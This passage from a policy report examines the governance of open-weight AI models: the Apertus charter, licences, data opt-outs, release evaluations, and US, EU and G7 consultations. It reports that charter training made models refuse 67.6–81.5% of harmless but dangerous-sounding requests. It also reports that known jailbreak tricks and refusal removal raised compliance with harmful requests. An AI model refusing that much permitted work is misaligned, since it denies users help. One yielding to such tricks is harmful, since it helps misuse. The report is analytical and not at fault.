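Only the smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage. The developers dropped the stage for the 70-billion-parameter model because it had damaged that model's mathematical ability in early trials. After the release, they found that an inconsistent software setting had caused the damage. With the setting fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%.

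Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, says that version 1.5 follows the charter more closely, although its main chat service uses the larger model. The claim may still be right, because an earlier stage had already raised the two models' charter scores by 22.5 and 21.3 points. In that stage, the judges rated general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, without using the charter. The charter test therefore partly measures the general quality of answers, and a higher score does not show that a model's values have become more Swiss.

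The same training made both models refuse far more often on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger one's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues note that the test includes some requests a model may reasonably refuse. Still, under the charter, answers should be helpful as well as harmless, and almost everyone in the survey approved of both. The developers could not tell from this approval how many harmless questions a model should refuse to stop one harmful answer.

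### A procedure for revising a charter

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to carry out the kind of revision that the Swiss developers promised. They write about publicly backed national models, with Denmark as their example. A deliberative body would review the charter regularly, and every provision would have one of three labels:

- **Settled:** nobody has a material objection to it.
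- **Contested:** the charter prints a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined:** the charter deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the laws of two countries conflict.

Climate campaigners might contest the preference for gradual over abrupt change in clause 7.6 of the Apertus charter and want the AI to treat rapid change as equally reasonable. To get a minority version of the clause, they would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it belongs to an identifiable group rather than a few individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. The body that drafted the main version would also draft the minority version, because a badly written one would be easy to ignore.

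This would keep some of the disagreement recorded at the visioning workshop while still producing a text that developers can use. It would also leave a record that critics could cite as evidence of unfairness if the same group's position appeared as the minority version in every edition.

Beltoft and colleagues would let the people who train or deploy a model decide how it responds when a user asks about a contested subject. The model could present both positions, follow the main version by default while some deployments use the minority version, or pass the question to a person. Open weights suit the second option well because an organisation can train its own copy on the minority version, but it can also train that copy to ignore the settled provisions.

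The researchers simulated the process with software agents to test whether hostile participants could ruin such a charter. The charter stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. Reliably filling three-quarters of the seats with well-meaning people is a large part of the problem, and the simulation does not show how to choose them. The researchers also acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes value judgements before anyone has authorised them to.

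### Writing principles into a licence

Two earlier collaborations relied more on law than on training. BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, brought together more than a thousand researchers to build the language model BLOOM. They wrote an ethical charter naming values such as inclusivity, openness, responsibility and multilingualism. The charter guided the project's members but could not bind people who later downloaded the model, so the collaboration wrote one of the first Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) for them.

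The licence lets people use, modify and share BLOOM but forbids 13 kinds of use, including spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice, and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. BigCode, a later collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, used a similar licence for its StarCoder programming models.

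These licences turn a community's principles into terms a court can apply. But to enforce them, a rights holder has to discover the forbidden use, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. BigScience was a temporary research project and had no legal department to do this. The model also works just as well for somebody who breaks the terms. The licence probably has most influence on companies and universities, whose lawyers read licences before anyone installs the software.

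The restrictions also conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so the Open Source Initiative says BLOOM and StarCoder2 would meet its Open Source AI Definition only with different licences. Danish Contractor, from BLOOM's model governance group, had joined the Initiative's working group on BLOOM and later helped review the model, so the disagreement was not due to a lack of contact between the two communities.

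Both sets of rules came from open, multinational processes with many volunteers, and no developer can fully satisfy both. A ban on using a model to predict crime protects people the police might wrongly suspect, but it also lets someone other than the user decide which purposes are acceptable, which the open source movement has always rejected. More participation in either process might not have removed the conflict, because the two began from different ideas of what a licence is for.

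Apertus combines a permissive licence with a separate usage policy. To download the smaller model from Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page, users must share their email address and agree to both the Apache 2.0 licence and an acceptable use policy. The developers can then contact them about updates. But the Apache licence allows redistribution, so someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see the policy or appear on the contact list.

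### Letting people keep their data out

A website owner can take part in a more limited way by refusing to supply training data. Most sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Developers who respect the file usually check it only when they collect a page. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2016 would remain in collections made before the block.

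The Apertus developers applied these refusals retroactively. They retrieved every robots.txt file they could reach, as of January 2025, from the million web domains that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that point, they removed its pages from all the data collected between 2013 and 2024. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by about 4%.

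With this method, the developers respected refusals but did not seek consent. If a site had no available robots.txt file, they treated its pages as usable. The site's owner controls that file, so a novelist who publishes chapters on someone else's platform cannot use it to withhold them.

How developers treat missing information matters even more for images. Xu and colleagues compared two rules for one large collection of web pages with pictures. Keeping only pages from sites in their robots.txt records would have discarded about 96% of the collection. Removing only pages from sites known to object discarded about 2%, and the developers chose this rule. Some other image datasets record where a picture is stored but not the page on which it appeared, so the developers could not apply the owners' refusals to them, and they disclosed this.

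BigCode let programmers check whether its dataset, The Stack, contained their code and ask to have it removed. The Apertus developers trained on a dataset derived from The Stack, so those removals carried over to their model. Developers who reuse a cleaned dataset therefore respect earlier removal requests without having to enforce them themselves.

A refusal is much harder to honour if it arrives after training. Swiss AI tries to meet requests to delete personal data by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to replace their copies every six months, but it cannot make them do so, and nobody has a list of all the machines that still hold an old version.

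New weights may not solve the problem even for people who install them. The developers built Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train Apertus 1.0. If a site opted out after they trained Apertus 1.0, the new filter keeps its pages out of the additional data, but the weights may still reflect what the model learned from those pages unless the developers retrain from scratch.

The developers used a method called Goldfish loss to make the model less able to reproduce long texts exactly. During training, the model skips predicting some words in each passage. In tests on Apertus 1.0, this largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The method helps publishers who fear that a model will reprint their articles, but it doesn't help those who object to any use of them.

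### Who can stop a release

The decision to release Apertus depended partly on a manual evaluation. Evaluators checked whether the models would help with weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, among other risks, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could block a model's release. Because people can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, the evaluators also tested versions whose refusals they had removed. They also gave independent outsiders early access to these versions.

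This tests what a criminal could download. The standard model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of requests that used known tricks to get round its refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main protection against malicious use is the model's limited ability rather than its training to refuse. That protection will weaken as the models improve. According to Schlag, Apertus 2.0 could be up to ten times the size of the first version.

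Early access lets outsiders find problems, but it does not in itself give them a veto. The developers keep the detailed test criteria private because publishing them could help criminals, and they provide the evaluation report only on request. Most people who might be affected therefore cannot check what the evaluators counted as acceptable.

The evaluators of Apertus 1.0 found that the model was worse at resisting false medical claims in languages with little training data. They decided that this should not block the release because Apertus did much better in this area than other open-weight models. Speakers of those languages would bear most of the risk, but the developers decided that it was acceptable.

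OpenAI consulted outsiders on narrower questions before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, also under the Apache 2.0 licence. It asked software developers what they wanted from an open-weight model. To test safety, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Outside experts reviewed this method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. The company had itself chosen to postpone the release that July to run more safety tests. Developers and outside experts could influence the model's usefulness and the safety tests respectively, but OpenAI set the risk threshold and made the final decision.

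Moonshot kept even more of the process to itself when it assessed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. None of the three developers gave the public, or the people most exposed to a model's failures, formal power to delay publication.

The table follows several principles to the people who can enforce them, and marks where later changes to a model break the connection.

| Principle | Where developers put it | Who enforces it | Where the link breaks |
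|---|---|---|---|
| A model should refuse harmful requests | Weights trained with the charter | The developer during training, then whoever runs the copy | A user fine-tunes the model or removes its refusals |
| A chatbot should follow the charter in conversation | Recommended standing instructions, which summarise the charter | Each organisation that runs the chatbot | The organisation deletes or rewrites the instructions |
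| Nobody should use a model for certain purposes | BLOOM and StarCoder2 licences | The rights holder, through the courts | Somebody shares a modified copy without the terms, or ignores them |
| Anyone may use a model for any purpose | Open source licence | The rights holder; critics who challenge a false "open source" label | A company adds restrictions to its modified version |
| Website owners may refuse to supply data | Filtered training data | The developer, before training | The refusal comes too late, or another developer trains the model on the missing pages |
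| Nobody should publish a dangerous model | Evaluation before release | The developer | Somebody adds dangerous abilities after the evaluation, when nobody can recall the weights |

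## From consultation to law and international policy

Developers can decide whether to publish a model's weights unless a law restricts that choice. Officials usually consult outsiders before writing such rules, but they keep the final decision. The result can range from a binding duty to a report that nobody has to act on. The United States, the European Union and the Group of Seven (G7) governments have each consulted on open models in quite different ways.

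### The American call for comments

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about advanced models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, ran the consultation. Its notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared on 26 February and invited written comments from anyone until 27 March. A month is long enough for organisations with policy staff to respond, but too short for people who must first learn what model weights are.

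NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) reports 332 comments, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362. NTIA also held two public events with policy and technology experts.

The commenters disagreed about whether to restrict open models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared open models with encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation without removing the risk. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive.

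In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and restrict access to weights only if the risks grew. This evidence would include the time between a new ability appearing in the leading closed models and in open ones, since the delay gives officials some warning. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model.

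The report had no legal force. It was advice to a president who left office six months later. President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it on the first day of his second term.

### American policy in late 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to new models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR Group explains in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners".

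Officials discussed the detailed framework for these reviews with technology companies but did not publish it. Three anonymous sources cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

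If the reports are right, the government reviews closed models but skips open-weight ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. One possible defence is that open models lag behind closed ones, so officials will usually have examined a closed model with similar abilities some months earlier. But officials would not learn from that review whether an open model's developer had removed dangerous material from its training data, or how easily users could undo the model's refusals.

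Congress has meanwhile been more interested in competition with China. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The administration's position is less clear. An August strategy names 15 technology areas in which the United States intends to lead, but *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

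### Drafting the European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which include foundation models. The Act describes these duties broadly and provides for a code of practice that shows developers how to meet them.

The European Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could respond through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The participants included companies, academics and civil society groups, divided among four working groups. The experts published several drafts and revised each one after taking comments.

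Everyone could comment on the same drafts, but some participants had other ways to reach the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using insider interviews and lobbying papers. They found that civil society groups could often only react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among the consultancies that supported the drafting, as reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

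The two groups were not neutral, since they exist partly to oppose corporate lobbying. But the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) shows that at least one participant shared their concerns. Others praised the process as inclusive, although Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes complaints that its speed and technical difficulty kept people from taking part.

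There were practical reasons to talk to the companies separately. The code is voluntary, so it would achieve little if none of them signed it, and they know best which tests they can run. But they could also threaten not to sign, which gave them bargaining power that a writers' association did not have.

Successive drafts loosened and then tightened the code's requirements on fundamental rights. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional for companies to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Members of the European Parliament then urged the Commission to reject the code "if necessary" (ANSA, 2025). The final version, published that July, requires signatories to assess four named risks: chemical, biological and nuclear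 weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance, and one that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

### Open models under the AI Act

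The Act exempts some open models from part of its rules. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data.

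The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if their licences require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence has a revenue threshold, so the model would probably not qualify.

The exemption also disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when the calculations used in training exceed 10²⁵. A common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

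The larger Apertus 1.0 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, below the threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cross it after training on about 16 trillion tokens. The most capable open-weight models are therefore likely to face the full set of duties, including risk assessment.

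Legislators had settled these exemptions before the code's working groups first met, so participants could not widen or remove them, but the drafters did decide how the code would treat published weights. Signatories have to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They do not have to protect a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This exception follows marginal-risk reasoning, and it means each stronger open release can reduce the security duties on other companies' models.

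The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines, and gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

### The G7's four labels

The G7's digital ministers approved a document on AI openness in Paris on 29 May 2026. It covers only what counts as open, not how models should behave or when developers should release them. The document is a "non-binding reference" (G7, 2026), so no company has to use its labels.

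The French government, which held the G7 presidency, worked with the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for three months. OSI staff helped draft the text and took part in the negotiations, according to Open Source Initiative (2026). Ministers also thanked unnamed "other members of the community", but OSI describes no public call for comments on a draft. The OECD supplied a background paper on the economic benefits of openness. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* notes that the paper left the risks for future research.

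All four labels require a developer to release the weights and the code needed to run them free of charge.

| Label | Licence | Further requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or revenue | None | Kimi K3 |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | None | DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Training code, and the training data unless sharing it is impossible | A medical model released with everything except patient records |
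| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Training code and all the training data | OLMo |

"Open Weights" is narrower here than the ordinary term "open-weight model", which covers the first two rows.

The labels form a single scale, but they depend on both what a developer publishes and what the licence allows. BLOOM's developers published far more than the weights, yet the licence's ban on certain uses puts the model in the lowest class, with models whose developers disclosed almost nothing about training. Apertus is hard to place too, because its licence is open source but people who download the model must accept a separate usage policy.

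*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the industry analysts at RedMonk, applies the labels to 40 current models with downloadable weights. Half were Weights Available, half were Open Weights, and none qualified for either open source class. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because it did not consider them competitive. It expects "open weights" to become the usual term and welcomes this, since companies could advertise some openness without weakening the meaning of "open source".

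### A small partnership revises a public definition

The G7's Open Source AI label broadly follows the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), but its rule on training data differs. Under the OSAID, the developer's duty depends on the kind of data. The G7 text allows a developer to withhold data only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible".

| Training data | OSAID | G7's Open Source AI |
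|---|---|---|
| Patient records protected by law | Describe them | Describe them |
| Web pages that the developer has no right to redistribute | Say where to find them | Describe them and say where to find them |
| Public data that the developer could legally redistribute | Saying where to find it can be enough | Share it |
| Recordings that a community wants kept private, although no law protects them | Describe them and explain why they cannot be shared | Share them or lose the label |
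| Data that the developer publishes in full | Describe it as well | No description required |

The G7 rule is mostly an improvement for people who want to inspect or rebuild a model, because it makes publication the norm and gives developers fewer excuses not to publish. It also comes closer to what critics of the OSAID had asked for, and its two open source labels resemble the pair Stefano Zacchiroli had suggested.

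The rule is worse for communities whose wishes have no legal protection. Participants in the visioning workshop wanted some cultural knowledge to stay closed, and the OSAID allows this. Under the G7 text, a developer who respected such a wish could use only the Open Weights label. Dropping the description of published data is also a loss, because readers cannot tell from a huge file of text how the developer chose or labelled it.

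Whether publishing a dataset is "legally impossible" also depends on the country, a problem OSI had raised about Pythia's dataset, the Pile. Under the G7 rule, a developer in Japan might have to publish a dataset that an American competitor would only have to describe.

The wording leaves some doubt about how strict the rule is. The label covers weights, code "and possibly full training data", which RedMonk read as making the data optional, but the next sentence allows exceptions only in cases of impossibility. In the official version published by the G7, the glossary states that the information about data "must should include" a list of items. This is apparently an editing error, and it leaves unclear whether the ministers meant the list to be compulsory or only recommended.

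Training data was the most disputed part of the OSAID, but the people who had argued about it had no evident chance to comment on the new rule. A few negotiators can fix an inconsistency faster than 50 volunteers, and OSI had already heard two years of public criticism. Still, the document names "community-driven" openness as its first principle, and a month of public comments on the draft would have fitted that principle. Those comments might also have caught the problem with community data and the stray word.

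### Buying as a way to set rules

Governments also buy AI systems, and a purchasing rule can have legal force without a new law on AI. A city buying a chatbot to answer questions about its services could exclude any bidder that does not document its training data, or give documentation a share of the points when it compares bids. The contract could also require the supplier to keep the documentation up to date. If the supplier broke this requirement, the city could withhold payment or go to court.

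Excluding bidders is risky when few products meet the standard. If the city accepted only models with the G7's Open Source AI label, none of the 40 in RedMonk's sample could win. Awarding points for openness is more flexible. If price and quality are worth up to 80 points and openness up to 20, an open model scoring 60 + 15 = 75 would beat a closed one scoring 70 + 2 = 72, but a poor model could not win on openness alone.

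In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain basic documents from the seller, such as a usage policy and a model card. This instruction was meant to carry out an order against ideological bias, and it does not require sellers to provide weights or training data. No government appears to have a general purchasing rule that requires open training data, although the visioning workshop proposed a similar rule for publicly funded systems.

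American purchasing policy on open models is mostly about their country of origin. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans as one of the tools the United States is using against Chinese models instead of a general ban. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that agencies that need to customise models and run them on their own computers should prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones. Hedlin also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards, and to pay only on delivery. If the standards also included documentation or open data, as they could, whoever wrote them would have more influence over developers than most of the consultations described here.

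Purchasing rules reach only companies that want the contract. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to governments can ignore them.

### Showing that a consultation changed something

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations asked American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Less than two weeks later, journalists reported that the White House would exempt open models from its reviews.

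The statement may have had an effect, but the sequence of events is weak evidence that it did. The June order gave several federal agencies 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), and the statement came on day 52. Officials may already have decided on the exemption because open models were less capable, or because they did not want to slow American developers in the competition with China. Some signatories may also have made the same case privately months earlier.

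To show influence, a researcher would need at least:

- dated drafts from before and after the comments, including internal ones;
- the comments themselves, and records of private meetings;
- the drafters' reasons for each important change;
- the requests they refused, with reasons.

Counting refusals matters because anyone who makes a hundred requests will see a few in the final text by chance. Points on which two groups asked for opposite things are also more informative than overall acceptance rates. Suppose EU drafters accepted 30 of 50 requests from companies and 10 of 50 from charities. The companies may have had three times the influence, or they may have asked mostly for small corrections that the drafters were happy to make. If the companies also won most of the conflicts with charities, unequal influence would be a better explanation.

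| Process | Public evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report | Comments and the final report | What NTIA would have written without the comments |
| US order of June 2026 | The signed order and accounts of a rejected draft | Whose objections led to which changes |
| EU code | Successive drafts and some lobbying papers | Why the drafters made each change |
| G7 document | The OSAID, the final text and OSI's account | Who proposed the new rule on data, and what the governments rejected |

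NTIA wrote that it based its findings "in large part" on the feedback it received. It assessed marginal risk, as the organisers of the Princeton–Stanford workshop had recommended. But it may have planned to do so anyway, and it published no earlier draft that would show whether its approach had changed. NTIA advised monitoring the risks without restricting weights, which gave both the Center for Data Innovation and the Center for AI Policy part of what they had asked for, so either could claim to have influenced the advice.

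The EU process left better evidence, including some public lobbying papers. One of these, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, in the German parliament's lobby register, criticises the second draft as "overly prescriptive". A researcher can check which of the paper's objections the third draft met, but that would not separate its effect from that of Meta, the American government and others making similar complaints at the time.

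The strongest sign of outside influence in the American case comes from outside any consultation. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, citing "certain aspects" he did not like. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). BGR Group compared the two versions and found that both notable differences were in the section on early access to models. These events are consistent with the callers having influenced the order, but nobody has published what they asked for.

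Officials could make influence easier to trace by replying to the main proposals in public. American agencies already have to do this when they make binding regulations, because courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored significant comments. NTIA had no such duty because it was writing a report, and neither did the White House when it drafted its voluntary framework.
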